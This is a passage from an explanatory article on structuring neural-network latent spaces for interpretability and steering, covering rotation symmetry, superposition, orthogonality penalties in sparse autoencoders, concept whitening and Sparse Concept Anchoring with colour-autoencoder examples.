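# Imposing structure on latent embeddings to make learned representations interpretable and steerable

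## Latent spaces and the freedom that training leaves in them

A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, transforms that list layer by layer, and computes its output from the last one. The list at a given layer is the input's latent embedding, also called an activation or a representation. All the embeddings of a layer lie in its latent space. Training adjusts the network's weights to produce good outputs but doesn't specify where in the latent space an input should land, so the coordinates of an embedding usually have no meaning that a person could identify. Some researchers have tried to change this by partly fixing how the embeddings are arranged during training, so that people can read them and edit them to change what the network does.

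### An autoencoder for colours

Even very small networks have the problem. An autoencoder consists of an encoder f, which compresses an input x into an embedding z, and a decoder g, which rebuilds the input from z. Colours make convenient inputs, because three numbers between 0 and 1 (the amounts of red, green and blue) describe each one completely. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, use them to test a method of placing chosen concepts. Training minimises the reconstruction loss, averaged over the training colours:

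loss(x) = ‖x − g(f(x))‖²

The usual measure of reconstruction error is the mean squared error, which here is the average of the squared differences between the input and output colours over the three channels. If a decoder returned middle grey, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), for pure red, (1, 0, 0), each channel would be off by 0.5, and the mean squared error would be 0.25.

If the training colours contain no green, two latent numbers are enough. The encoder can copy the amounts of red and blue into the embedding, and the decoder can write them back with a zero for green. The loss is then zero, with the first axis meaning "red" and the second meaning "blue".

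A second network does equally well. Its encoder turns every embedding by 45 degrees, which sends (a, b) to ((a − b)/√2, (a + b)/√2), and its decoder begins by turning the embedding back. If R is the matrix of the turn and Rᵀ the matrix of the reverse turn, then RᵀR is the identity, and

g(RᵀR f(x)) = g(f(x))

for every input.

| Colour (red, green, blue) | Embedding in the original network | Embedding in the turned network | Rebuilt colour in both |
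|---|---|---|---|
| purple (0.8, 0, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.14, 0.99) | (0.8, 0, 0.6) |
| violet (0.6, 0, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.14, 0.99) | (0.6, 0, 0.8) |
| dark red (0.8, 0, 0) | (0.8, 0) | (0.57, 0.57) | (0.8, 0, 0) |

In the rotated network, neither coordinate alone measures how red a colour is. Purple and dark red contain the same amount of red but differ in both coordinates. Purple and violet have the same second coordinate, even though they contain different amounts of red. The loss is the same for both networks, and it would be the same for a rotation by any angle, not only 45 degrees.

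An appendix to *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) proves that, for linear autoencoders of any size, rotating the latent space leaves every reconstruction unchanged. A linear readout that uses all the coordinates also loses nothing, because rotating its weights to match restores its output. Only readouts that use single coordinates get worse. Good reconstruction is therefore not evidence that any single coordinate represents a particular concept.

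A common extra loss term, used in variational autoencoders, pushes embeddings towards a bell-shaped distribution around zero, but it does not determine how the latent space is rotated. The distribution is the same in every direction, and *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (2018) shows that the idealised objective of these models has the same value for every rotation. According to *DSReg* (2026), recovering individual variables from such a space requires a signal that does change under rotation. A similar symmetry underlies the proof that unsupervised disentanglement, the separation of underlying factors from unlabelled data, is impossible without further assumptions.

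### How much freedom there is in practice

When the next layer of a network is linear, training leaves embeddings free to change by more than a rotation. If that layer multiplies an embedding h by a matrix W, any invertible matrix D can change h to Dh, provided that WD⁻¹ replaces W. D can stretch and shear the space as well as rotate it. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, tested this on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Every prediction stayed the same, but the cosine similarity between pairs of embeddings (a measure of the angle between them, from −1 to 1) changed by 0.13 on average. The lists of each embedding's ten nearest neighbours before and after had an average overlap of 0.72 (shared neighbours divided by all neighbours on either list), so one or two of the ten had typically changed.

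Cain inserted the matrix by hand, though, and training alone seems to have a milder effect. *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (2022) describes an autoencoder with a two-dimensional latent layer that was trained several times from scratch on handwritten digits. Each run gave the embeddings different coordinates but roughly the same distances from one another. In *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, a thesis that builds on this result, Maiorca (2026) argues that the same holds across architectures, with positions and axes depending on random initialisation while the angles between related concepts largely agree. If so, ordinary training determines much of the relative layout of a latent space but leaves its orientation to chance.

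Training does not leave the axes free in every layer. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that the axes matter wherever a network applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately, such as one that sets negative values to zero. The residual stream, the running vector that a language model's layers read from and write to, has no such operation, so its axes are free.

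### Concept directions and superposition

A concept can have its own direction, called a concept direction, even if the axes mean nothing. In the turned network above, the amount of red grows along the direction (0.71, 0.71), and projecting an embedding onto that direction recovers the amount. For purple, the projection is 0.14 × 0.71 + 0.99 × 0.71 = 0.8. According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks store concepts in this way. Barez and colleagues regard the hypothesis as a useful approximation because many readouts and edits along single directions work, but other concepts need more than one direction.

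Reading a concept from an embedding and writing it into one are separate operations that can use different vectors. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, gives the example of a language model that has just processed "The keys on the table". One vector may be used to detect that the subject is plural, while adding another to the embedding may make "are" more likely than "is".

An n-dimensional space can have at most n directions at right angles to one another. A network that stores more than n concepts must let some of their directions overlap, which is called superposition. Levine's illustration spaces five concept directions evenly in a plane, with 72 degrees between neighbours. When two neighbouring concepts A and B are both present at strength 1, reading along A gives 1 + cos 72° = 1.31 instead of 1, and the extra 0.31 is interference from B.

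Sharing dimensions between concepts is worthwhile when few concepts occur together. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works out the smallest case, in which two concepts share one dimension with opposite signs. A decoder that reads positive values as one concept and negative values as the other errs only when both are present. If each concept occurs independently in one input out of a hundred, both are present in one input out of ten thousand.

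Shi and colleagues also distinguish superposition from rotation. Rotating an embedding by 45 degrees makes every coordinate mix two concepts, but the concept directions stay at right angles, and rotating back restores the original embedding. In superposition, the concept directions overlap, and no rotation removes the overlap. Researchers can inspect this directly in toy models, where they know the concepts in advance, but Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Overlap does not always come from a shortage of dimensions. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) gives the example of "rock", "paper" and "scissors", which may share a subspace because of how they relate to one another.

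### Steering by addition and projection

Steering means changing a model's behaviour by editing its embeddings while it runs. Let v be a concept direction of length 1 and α a chosen strength. The two basic edits are

addition: z′ = z + αv

projection: z′ = z − (z·v)v

Addition moves the embedding towards the concept, or away from it if α is negative. Projection suppresses the concept by removing the part of the embedding that lies along v and keeping everything at right angles to it. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) applies both edits to emotions in language models, adding single directions and removing the component that lies in a whole subspace of emotion directions.

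In the original colour network, purple is z = (0.8, 0.6) and the direction for red is v = (1, 0). Then z·v = 0.8, and projecting out v leaves (0, 0.6), a pure blue. Adding αv with α = 0.1 gives (0.9, 0.6), a redder purple. Someone who made the same projection in the turned network, believing that its first axis still meant red, would change (0.14, 0.99) to (0, 0.99). The decoder would then rebuild a colour with 0.7 of red and 0.7 of blue, so red would fall by an eighth and blue would rise.

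Knowing the right direction fixes that error, but superposition limits even a correct edit. In Levine's pentagon, when A and B are both present, projecting out A lowers the reading along B from 1.31 to 0.90, below B's true strength of 1.

### Adding structure to training

Most proposals for shaping a latent space have a common form:

total loss = task loss + λ × structure term

The task loss measures how well the network performs its task; for the autoencoder, it is the reconstruction loss. The structure term, a kind of regulariser, is computed from the embeddings and is small when they have the desired arrangement. The weight λ sets the relative importance of the two.

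Fraser and Wielopolski use two structure terms. One spreads the embeddings of all examples apart, and the other draws the embeddings of a few labelled examples to an anchor, a direction the designer chose beforehand. The spreading term depends only on dot products between embeddings, which rotation preserves, so it can shape their relative layout but cannot tie red to the first axis. The anchor term is 1 − z·v, where z is the embedding and v is the fixed anchor. It is zero for a red embedding that lies exactly on v and 0.29 after a 45-degree rotation, so the two colour networks are no longer equally good when the loss includes this term.

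Loss terms are soft constraints. If they conflict with the task, training settles on a compromise, and the intended arrangement may be only partly in place at the end. A hard constraint is built into the architecture. Fraser and Wielopolski divide every embedding by its length, which puts all of them on a sphere of radius 1 whatever the weights and input. This guarantees only the shape, because the arrangement of embeddings can still rotate freely. Designers can also control which weights each example updates. Normally every example can change every weight. If examples of one concept can change only a chosen group of weights, the network has to store what it learns from them in that group.

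### Interpretable and steerable

Levine prefers the word "legible" to "interpretable", and calls a system legible to the extent that researchers and engineers can understand how it represents concepts internally. A system is steerable to the extent that developers and users can predictably change its behaviour with simple interventions at runtime. One would naturally expect a more legible system to be more steerable.

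The evidence so far shows only a weak link between interpretability and steerability, and it concerns directions found after training. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 sparse autoencoders on the embeddings of three language models. A sparse autoencoder splits a model's embeddings into many readable features, only a few of which are active at once. The interpretability score measured how well a judge model could predict, from a short description of a feature, which texts would activate it. The steering score measured how well adding the feature's direction brought its concept into the model's text while keeping the text fluent and relevant to the instruction. The rank correlation between the two scores was about 0.30, which means that the more interpretable autoencoder also steered better in about 65% of pairs. When Wang and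 colleagues kept only features selected for their strong effect on the model's output, the correlation fell to about zero.

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) reports one case in which a feature was easy to interpret but unreliable for steering. The feature, labeled "references to the effects of coffee on health", steered a model well at strength 5, gave unexpected results at 6 and broke the output at 8. Directions built in during training might steer more reliably, and much of the case for imposing structure depends on whether they do.

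### The positions and what divides them

Some researchers only spread embeddings or concept directions apart, so that concepts interfere less. Fraser and Wielopolski reserve places for a few chosen concepts and leave training to determine the rest of the space. Concept bottleneck models, and related language models such as those in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), pass predictions through named concepts. Other researchers arrange a concept's values in a suitable shape, such as a circle for the days of the week. Researchers can also constrain the whole space without naming any concepts, for example by allowing only a few units to be active at a time. The opposing view is that a network should train without any of these constraints and that researchers should look for its structure afterwards.

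The disagreements come down to four questions, and the most obvious is whether imposing structure raises the task loss. The rotation argument suggests that some structure does not, because many networks have the same loss and a structure term can select one whose red direction lies on the first axis. Forbidding overlap may raise the loss, however, if the network needs more concepts than it has dimensions. Levine lists how low the task loss can go under a given limit on overlap as an open problem, even for toy models.

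A structure term that draws red examples to an axis does not by itself keep other information off that axis, so an axis labeled "red" may also encode other things. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* argues that steering is more precise along a direction the model already uses to form its predictions than along one estimated afterward, though overlap between directions can spoil edits along either. Fraser and Wielopolski's networks have four or five latent dimensions, and an arrangement that holds there may not hold in models with thousands, or after further training without the structure term.

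## Spreading concepts apart

One of the simplest ways to structure a latent space is to make the directions that represent different concepts as close to perpendicular as possible. The designer doesn't choose which direction represents each concept.

### The case for perpendicular directions

As Levine's pentagon showed, editing one concept also changes any other whose direction is not perpendicular to its own. Adding α units along a direction a changes the reading along a direction b by α times the cosine of the angle between them. If the directions for "formal" and "polite" had a cosine of 0.5, adding 4 units of formality would also add 2 units of politeness.

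A more careful edit can sometimes avoid this. For example, the neighbouring pentagon directions a = (1, 0) and b = (0.31, 0.95) add up to the embedding z = (1.31, 0.95), which contains both concepts at strength 1. Projecting a out of z also weakens b. But the vector r = (1, −0.325) is perpendicular to b and has a dot product of 1 with a, so r·z gives the strength of a, which is 1. Subtracting 1 × a from z then removes a and leaves b intact.

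The correction multiplies any noise in the embedding by the length of r, which is 1/sin θ, where θ is the angle between a and b. This factor is only 1.05 at 72 degrees, but it is 7.1 at about 8 degrees (a cosine of 0.99). The correction also needs spare dimensions. When all five directions of the pentagon are in use, correcting one requires a vector perpendicular to the other four, and the plane contains none.

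In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also base their argument on noise. In theory, a network can recover overlapping concepts exactly if few are active at once and there is no noise. With noise, the guarantees weaken as the overlap grows, so a model should make more mistakes when combining concepts whose directions are close. They tested this on Meta's language model Llama 3.2 3B with questions that chain two facts, such as the birth year of the author of *1984*. They kept only questions where the model knew both facts separately, recorded its embedding for each fact, subtracted the average embedding of similar prompts, and measured the angle between the two results. The model answered the combined question less reliably when the angle was small. Across groups of questions sorted by overlap, the correlation between overlap and accuracy was −0.855.

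Correlations between group averages usually overstate how well a measure predicts single cases, but other experiments also linked overlap to errors. Overlap between a fact and a language predicted which facts the model would fail to recall in that language. Small networks trained on artificial commands such as "jump twice" failed more often on commands whose parts overlapped more, and networks trained on more of the possible commands kept the parts closer to perpendicular. None of these experiments tested whether pushing concepts apart reduces errors. Broader training could improve both the geometry and the accuracy without one causing the other.

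### Unit length and repulsion

The dot product of two embeddings depends on their lengths as well as the angle between them. If a structure term penalised dot products directly, the network could reduce the penalty by shrinking every embedding. Dividing each embedding by its length prevents this, because the dot product of two unit vectors is the cosine of the angle between them.

Normalising removes one degree of freedom. In the two-number colour network, dark red at (0.8, 0) and pure red at (1, 0) would both become (1, 0), so the network would need a third number to tell them apart.

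Loshchilov, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *nGPT*, applied unit length throughout a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. They normalised the embeddings and also the vectors that make up the weight matrices. In their model, each block of a layer proposes a point on the sphere, and the running embedding h takes a learned step towards it before returning to length 1:

h ← Norm(h + α(h_block − h))

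Because cosines never exceed 1, using them directly would make the output probabilities too even, so the model also learns scaling factors that sharpen the probabilities. A model with 1 billion parameters needed 20,000 training steps to reach a loss that the ordinary version reached after 200,000, though each step took up to 80% longer. Loshchilov and Ginsburg (2026), in *Training nGPT*, later trained normalised models with up to 30 billion parameters. The largest matched the loss of its unnormalised counterpart with about half the training text and roughly 6% overhead, although they had also changed the optimiser and the learning-rate schedule. Unit length therefore seems compatible with efficient training at a realistic scale. It doesn't separate embeddings by itself, since they could all have length 1 and still crowd into a small patch of the sphere.

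To prevent crowding, Fraser and Wielopolski add a pairwise repulsion penalty to their colour autoencoder. For a batch of B examples with normalised embeddings ẑ, the penalty is the average, over all pairs of different examples, of the cosine raised to a power p:

penalty = 1/(B(B − 1)) × Σ_{i≠j} (ẑᵢ·ẑⱼ)ᵖ

They set p to 100, which makes the penalty very selective.

| Cosine | Angle | Penalty with p = 2 | Penalty with p = 100 |
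|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 8° | 0.98 | 0.37 |
| 0.95 | 18° | 0.90 | 0.006 |
| 0.9 | 26° | 0.81 | 0.00003 |
| 0.5 | 60° | 0.25 | 8 × 10⁻³¹ |
| −0.99 | 172° | 0.98 | 0.37 |

With p = 100, the penalty's slope is about 12,500 times steeper at a cosine of 0.99 than at 0.9. Embeddings that nearly coincide therefore strongly repel each other, while those 26 degrees apart (a cosine of 0.9) hardly interact. A large power keeps embeddings from nearly coinciding but does little to make them perpendicular, whereas a power of 2 keeps pushing them apart until their cosine is close to zero.

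Any even power also repels opposite vectors, as the last row shows. This discourages the arrangement that Shi and colleagues analysed, in which two concepts share a dimension with opposite signs. Keeping such concepts off the same line helps with suppression, because projecting out a direction removes everything along that line, whatever its sign. It is less natural for concepts that are opposite in meaning, such as hot and cold.

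Fraser and Wielopolski's penalty acts on examples, so it pushes two almost identical reds apart just as it would a red and a blue that were equally close. Separating concepts requires a list of concept directions, which a sparse autoencoder provides. Its decoder holds a direction for each feature and rebuilds an embedding by adding up the directions of the active features. *OrtSAE* (2025) describes a penalty on high cosine similarity between these directions. With 65,536 features, there are about 2.1 billion pairs of directions, too many to check at every step, so the method splits the features into blocks and compares only those within the same block. The number of comparisons then grows in proportion to the number of features rather than its square.

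### The limit on separation

When there are more features than dimensions, some overlap is unavoidable. The Welch bound (1974) gives the minimum average overlap. For d vectors of length 1 in m dimensions, the average squared dot product over all pairs, including each vector paired with itself, is at least 1/m. This is because the d × d matrix of dot products has at most m non-zero eigenvalues, which add up to d. The sum of their squares equals the sum of the squared dot products, and it is smallest when all m eigenvalues equal d/m.

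Leaving out the pairs of a vector with itself gives a lower limit on the average squared overlap between different features:

μ ≥ (d/m − 1)/(d − 1)

The whole set of feature directions is called the dictionary, and the average μ is its self-coherence, though some authors use that term for the largest overlap instead. Levine's pentagon has d = 5 and m = 2, so the limit is 1.5/4 = 0.375. Its self-coherence is also 0.375, so no arrangement of five directions in a plane has a lower average.

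*Towards Isolated Interventions via Almost Orthogonal Features in Language Models* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) uses a dictionary of 65,536 features for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model with 2,304-dimensional embeddings. Here d/m is 28.4, so μ is at least 27.4/65,535, or about 0.00042. The square root gives the smallest possible typical overlap, a cosine of 0.0205, or an angle of 88.8 degrees.

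Random directions do almost as well, with a typical overlap of 1/√2,304, or 0.0208. A separation penalty in such a space therefore can't improve much on random directions, and is mainly useful for undoing alignments that training has produced. It also depends on few features being active at once. If 20 features are active at strength 1 with random signs, the other 19 disturb the reading of any one by about 0.09. If thousands were active, the disturbance would be larger than the signal.

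The Welch bound concerns the average overlap between directions. If every pair may overlap a little, the number of directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows this using random directions that are nearly perpendicular.

### An orthogonality penalty in Gemma 2 2B

Miller and colleagues begin with a theorem about how self-coherence affects edits. Let Z be a list of d concept strengths and let the columns of a matrix D be the unit-length feature directions, so that the embedding is X = DZ. Reading every concept along its own direction gives DᵀX = GZ, where G = DᵀD contains the dot products between all features. If the features were perpendicular, G would be the identity matrix I and every reading would be correct. A fixed matrix A then turns strengths into output scores, which a softmax converts to probabilities.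 The ideal output is softmax(AZ), and the model's output is softmax(AGZ).

Now raise one concept by δ. The expected squared distance between the ideal and actual probabilities, averaged over the choice of concept, is at most

½‖A‖² E‖(G − I)Z‖² + ½‖A‖² δ² (d − 1)μ

where ‖A‖ is the most by which A can stretch a vector and E denotes the average over inputs. The first term covers the mismatch that overlap causes even without an edit. The second comes from the edit itself. Raising one concept by δ changes the reading of another by δ times their dot product, and the squares of these changes, summed over the other d − 1 concepts, average δ²(d − 1)μ. If K randomly chosen concepts are active with independent strengths of mean zero and variance σ², the whole bound simplifies to ½‖A‖²(d − 1)μ(Kσ² + δ²).

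Lower self-coherence lowers this bound, but the guarantee is weak for a dictionary as large as Gemma's. By the Welch bound, (d − 1)μ is at least 27.4, so the limit on the mismatch cannot fall below 13.7‖A‖²(Kσ² + δ²). The squared distance between two sets of probabilities is never more than 2, so the theorem is informative only if ‖A‖²(Kσ² + δ²) is below about 0.15. The theorem also assumes that the embedding is an exact sum of features and that everything between the readings and the softmax is linear, but Miller and colleagues edit Gemma after layer 12 of 26, which leaves 14 nonlinear layers before the softmax. The theorem gives a reason to try the penalty, but only the experiment can show whether the penalty works.

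They started from an existing sparse autoencoder that keeps the 20 strongest features for each token (a word or piece of a word) and sets the rest to zero. They trained it further on MetaMathQA, a collection of 395,000 mathematics problems with worked solutions, using the loss

‖x̂ − x‖²/‖x‖² + λ Σ_{j<k} (f_j·f_k)²

The first part of the loss is the relative reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty that adds up the squared overlaps between feature directions, so it corresponds to an exponent of 2. At each step the penalty was computed on 1,024 randomly drawn features, so any particular pair came up about once in 4,100 steps. The experiments used penalty strengths λ of 0, 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴.

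They then froze the decoder, inserted the autoencoder into Gemma so that all information passed through it, and trained the model to work with it. The training used low-rank adaptation, which adds small trainable matrices to the existing weights. The method therefore changes the model instead of only analyzing it, but it adapts a pretrained model rather than shaping one from the start.

Overlap between the features fell steadily as λ rose. Accuracy on GSM8K, a test of grade-school math problems, did not change significantly. It was just below the 66.5% to 77.7% that others had reported for 7-billion-parameter models trained on the same data.

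To test steering, Miller and colleagues found 12 features that stood for male first names and chose 30 GSM8K problems about men or boys. They put each name into each problem and swapped its feature for each of the other 11, giving 3,960 cases. Whenever the original name's feature became active, they set it to zero and added the new name's feature at a strength of 200. A clean swap would remove the old name, introduce the new one and leave the arithmetic correct. They also ran smaller tests with five animals and five locations.

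| Concepts swapped | New concept appears: no penalty | New concept appears: λ = 10⁻⁴ | Correct answers: no penalty | Correct answers: λ = 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First names | 62.2% | 74.9% | 60–66% | 60–66% |
| Animals | 90.6% | 93.4% | 62.8% | 72.5% |
| Locations | 60.0% | 56.4% | 91.4% | 91.4% |

The range for first names covers all penalties and insertion strengths. An earlier version of the paper reports 60.1% and 70.9% for how often the new name appeared, a slightly smaller gain. The penalty did not help for locations, perhaps because a solution often doesn't need to mention the place again. In a separate example, the researchers replaced "Jerry" with a feature for the prefix "aqua". The model wrote about Aquaman and still correctly calculated that he would write 624 pages a year.

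The penalty helped mainly with inserting a name. Removal was already nearly perfect without it, partly because the researchers had considered only insertion strengths at which the old name almost never survived. Separation was originally proposed to keep edits from affecting other concepts, and direct measurements of this are mixed. In the animal test, a score for how much of the wording survived rose from 0.76 to 0.82 with the strictest penalty, while measured disturbance among the features did not clearly change. In the location test, the wording score stayed the same and the disturbance fell from 0.24 to 0.18.

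A repeat of the experiment on Llama 3.2 1B, with a smaller autoencoder placed three-quarters of the way through the model, supports the result for names. There, stronger penalties made it easier both to insert new names and to remove old ones. Accuracy appeared lower with stronger penalties, but with only 180 cases the difference was within the margin of error.

To test whether features became harder to interpret as they moved apart, Miller and colleagues had a language model describe features from text that activated them, then match each description to one of five text snippets. It chose correctly 37% to 47% of the time, against 20% by chance, with no significant difference between penalties. Interpretability was therefore not very high, and separating the features appeared to change it little. The autoencoder with the strictest penalty used about two-thirds as many features as the one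 without a penalty. The researchers suggest that less redundant directions cover the space with fewer features, but say unstable training could also explain the drop.

### What perpendicular directions leave open

Perpendicular directions prevent linear interference at the edited layer, but later layers can still make the effect of one concept depend on another. Suppose x and y are the strengths of two perpendicular concepts, "not" and "good", and a unit in the next layer computes max(0, x + y − 1). The unit outputs 1 when both strengths are 1, and 0 when either concept is absent. Suppressing "not" leaves the strength of "good" unchanged but removes its effect through that unit. A model needs such combinations to understand "not good", so no arrangement of directions is likely to eliminate them. In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin proposes that networks encode how features combine as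 well as the features.

Later layers can also reduce the harm that overlap causes. According to *Evidence for feature specific error correction in LLMs*, a network that computes with overlapping features must correct the interference between them while preserving the signal. If language models do this, the angle between two directions at one layer only roughly predicts how much editing one will affect the other in the output.

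A more basic objection is that related concepts perhaps should not be perpendicular at all. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained autoencoders to compress lists of which of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage of Wikipedia. Each word i had a direction wᵢ, and the network estimated its presence fᵢ as

f̂ᵢ = max(0, ‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σ_{j≠i} (wᵢ·wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ)

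where bᵢ is a learned offset. The sum in the middle is interference. For unrelated words it is noise, which a negative offset can filter out. But "December" and "Christmas" often occur together, so an overlap between their directions lets the presence of one serve as evidence for the other. The networks made use of this. Related words formed clusters, and the twelve months formed a circle on which seasonal words lay near their months.

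Overlap of this kind also requires smaller weights. Keeping all 10,000 words distinct and filtering out interference requires a total squared weight of about 10,000, or one per word, while using the correlations to compress the words into 1,000 dimensions requires only about 1,000. Weight decay, a common training term that favours small weights, therefore encourages this overlap. The clusters weakened when the compression was mild, but adding weight decay restored them. In a smaller test with 12 features arranged in a cycle, the network represented them as a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions, mostly as pairs of opposites when it had six to ten, and as perpendicular directions once it had twelve.

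Making the month vectors perpendicular would also erase the order of the months. Twelve perpendicular vectors of length 1 are all √2 apart, so January would be as far from February as from July. If the months are instead spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, neighbouring months are 0.52 apart and opposite months are 2 apart.

Whether spillover is an error therefore depends on the concepts. If a user lowers the probability a model gives to it being December, the model should probably also become less likely to mention Christmas. But changing the name Jerry to Jacob should change nothing else in the problem, so first names are a favourable test for a separation penalty. Clean edits to a few concepts don't require pushing all concepts apart. *SONI*, a project on fine-tuning with targeted noise, separates only chosen directions, on the premise that making every direction perpendicular would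 destroy a model's capacity. Concept whitening removes correlations between a layer's axes and then assigns some of those axes to named concepts.

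## Reserving a place for chosen concepts

A designer who cares about only a few concepts can decide before training where to place them in the latent space, and let training organize the rest. Nobody has to search for those concepts afterwards, and removing the reserved place is more likely to remove the whole concept.

### The case for deciding in advance

*Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts* (2026), Fraser's summary of the anchoring work, uses the Golden Gate Bridge as an example. Researchers who find several directions in a trained language model that control how often it mentions the bridge still can't tell whether they have found them all. Training may have spread the concept over directions that are active in different contexts, and suppressing three out of four leaves the fourth intact. In Manifund's *Concept control in transformers with sparse concept anchoring*, a funding page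 for the follow-up project, Fraser argues that no search after training can rule this out. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Concentration for Faithful Representation Intervention*, raised a similar doubt about edits to language models. The edits often worked, but nobody had examined whether researchers could locate the faithful concept.

Fraser and Wielopolski add that networks become harder to reshape after an early phase of training, which is a reason to reserve places for concepts early. They also expect the drawbacks to be small, because few concepts need a place. A sparse autoencoder found millions of features in Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet, and only a small share of them related to safety.

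Reserving a place for a concept does not by itself stop the network from also storing that concept elsewhere. Fraser hypothesized in 2025 that an anchored concept would act as an attractor, with related concepts settling around it during training. *Selective regularization for alignment-focused representation engineering* (2025) reports the first experiments on this idea.

### Concept whitening

An earlier method assigned axes to concepts in image classifiers. In *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020) objected to searching a trained network for concept directions. Such a search assumes that each concept's examples lie in one easily separated part of the space, and ordinary training gives no reason to expect that.

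Suppose a layer's embeddings average zero but vary ten times as much along the first axis as along the second. The examples of one concept centre on (10, 1) and those of another on (10, −1). The cosine between these centres is 99/101, or about 0.98, so the two concepts appear to share a direction even though their examples may not overlap.

Whitening removes this distortion. It subtracts the mean μ and multiplies by a matrix W, chosen so that every axis has variance 1 and no two axes are correlated:

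ψ(z) = W(z − μ), where WᵀW = Σ⁻¹

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings. In the example, W divides the first coordinate by ten, which moves the centres to (1, 1) and (1, −1). They are now perpendicular, but neither lies on an axis.

The embeddings stay white under any rotation or reflection Q, so the designer can choose any Q. Concept whitening uses the Q that maximises the average value of each concept's examples on that concept's axis. In the example, the new axes are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, and the centres move to (1.41, 0) and (0, 1.41).

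Chen and colleagues updated Q after every 20 batches of the main task, using separate images of each concept and holding the other weights fixed. The concept images therefore rotated the axes without directly moving the embeddings closer together.

A whitening layer replaced an existing normalisation layer in four pretrained networks that classify scenes, and each network was trained for one more pass over the data. With three concepts at a time, the largest change in accuracy was a fall from 54.5% to 53.9%. In a network with seven concepts, the average cosine similarity between examples of different concepts was 0.05, against about 0.74 in the ordinary version. Training a network to classify the concepts from its first few axes did not produce this separation.

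An axis assigned to a concept can represent only what its layer can compute. In the second layer of one network, the images with the highest values on the "airplane" axis mostly showed a white or grey object against blue. In the sixteenth layer, they showed airplanes. Suppressing "airplane" in the second layer would therefore mainly suppress that combination of colours.

Whitening also makes every pair of axes uncorrelated over the training data. If people and beds often appear together, two axes that measured them perfectly would be correlated, so at least one whitened axis must measure its concept imperfectly.

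### Sparse Concept Anchoring

Concept whitening rotates the axes to align with the concepts, whereas Fraser and Wielopolski's Sparse Concept Anchoring fixes the axis and trains the encoder to align the concept with it. The method normalises every embedding to length 1 (written ẑ), spreads embeddings apart with the pairwise repulsion penalty, and adds up to four terms that attract examples to chosen places or repel them.

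The table gives the value of each term for one embedding, ẑ = (−0.6, 0.8, 0, 0, 0), when the anchor for red is v = (1, 0, 0, 0, 0).

| Term | Formula | Applies to | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor at v | 1 − ẑ·v | labelled examples | 1.6 |
| Subspace of axes 1 and 2 | sum of ẑᵢ² over the other axes | labelled examples | 0 |
| Anti-anchor at −v | max(0, −ẑ·v) | all examples | 0.6 |
| Anti-subspace on axis 1 | ẑ₁² | all examples | 0.36 |

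The anchor term sets a single direction, while the subspace term confines labelled examples to a set of axes, and training determines their positions within that subspace. With two axes, for example, they can lie anywhere on a circle. The anti-anchor term penalises embeddings within 90 degrees of a chosen direction, and the anti-subspace term penalises any nonzero component along a chosen axis. Neither repelling term needs labels.

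Because the anti-subspace term applies to all examples, it pushes red off the axis reserved for red. Suppose red has the value c on that axis and receives a label 8% of the time, as it did in the main experiments. With weights λₐ for the anchor term and λᵣ for the anti-subspace term, the average loss from the two is

0.08 λₐ(1 − c) + λᵣc²

If we ignore the other terms, this is smallest at c = 0.04 λₐ/λᵣ. With equal weights, red would settle at c = 0.04, almost perpendicular to its anchor. λₐ would need to be 25 times λᵣ to keep red aligned with its anchor.

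Fraser and Wielopolski avoid the conflict by changing the weights over the 1,500 training steps. The anti-subspace term is strong at the start, which clears the axis while the network is still easy to reshape. The anchor term takes over at around step 200 and draws red into the cleared space. By step 750, the anti-subspace term has faded almost to zero. Ten hand-chosen pairs of step and weight set the schedule for the attracting and repelling terms, and the values in between are filled in automatically.

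They tuned these schedules by watching plots of the latent space as it formed, and found no fixed weights that worked well in any experiment. According to Manifund, when Fraser later anchored red in a small transformer, the anchor term could keep a constant weight but the repulsion term still needed a schedule. With constant repulsion, a colour's alignment no longer fell off properly as the colour became less red.

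### Labels for the colour experiments

The training data were 512 colours, spaced evenly through the cube of possible red, green and blue values. Each time a colour came up, it received the label "red" with probability

p = 0.08 × [r(1 − g/2 − b/2)]⁸

Pure red gets a label 8% of the time, the dark red (0.8, 0, 0) 1.3%, the orange (1, 0.5, 0) 0.8%, and white never. The labels are deliberately unreliable, to imitate automatic labelling of web text.

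Each network was trained on 96,064 examples, of which about 83 had the label. There were only 512 distinct colours and each appeared about 188 times, so pure red received about 15 of the labels and nearby colours received the rest. The fraction of labelled examples, 0.09%, is small partly because the same few colours were repeated so often. An abstract concept would appear in far more varied forms in a language model's training data, and might need more labels to cover them.

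The first experiments, from 2025, labelled pure red half the time and also pulled vivid colours towards the plane of the first two axes. Red settled near its anchor, and the other primary and secondary colours ended up evenly spaced around a circle, although only red had a fixed position. This is weak support for the idea that an anchor acts as an attractor, because the plane was part of the design and hues form a ring anyway. *Selective regularization for alignment-focused representation engineering* also lists the simplicity of colour as a limitation.

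### Suppressing and deleting red

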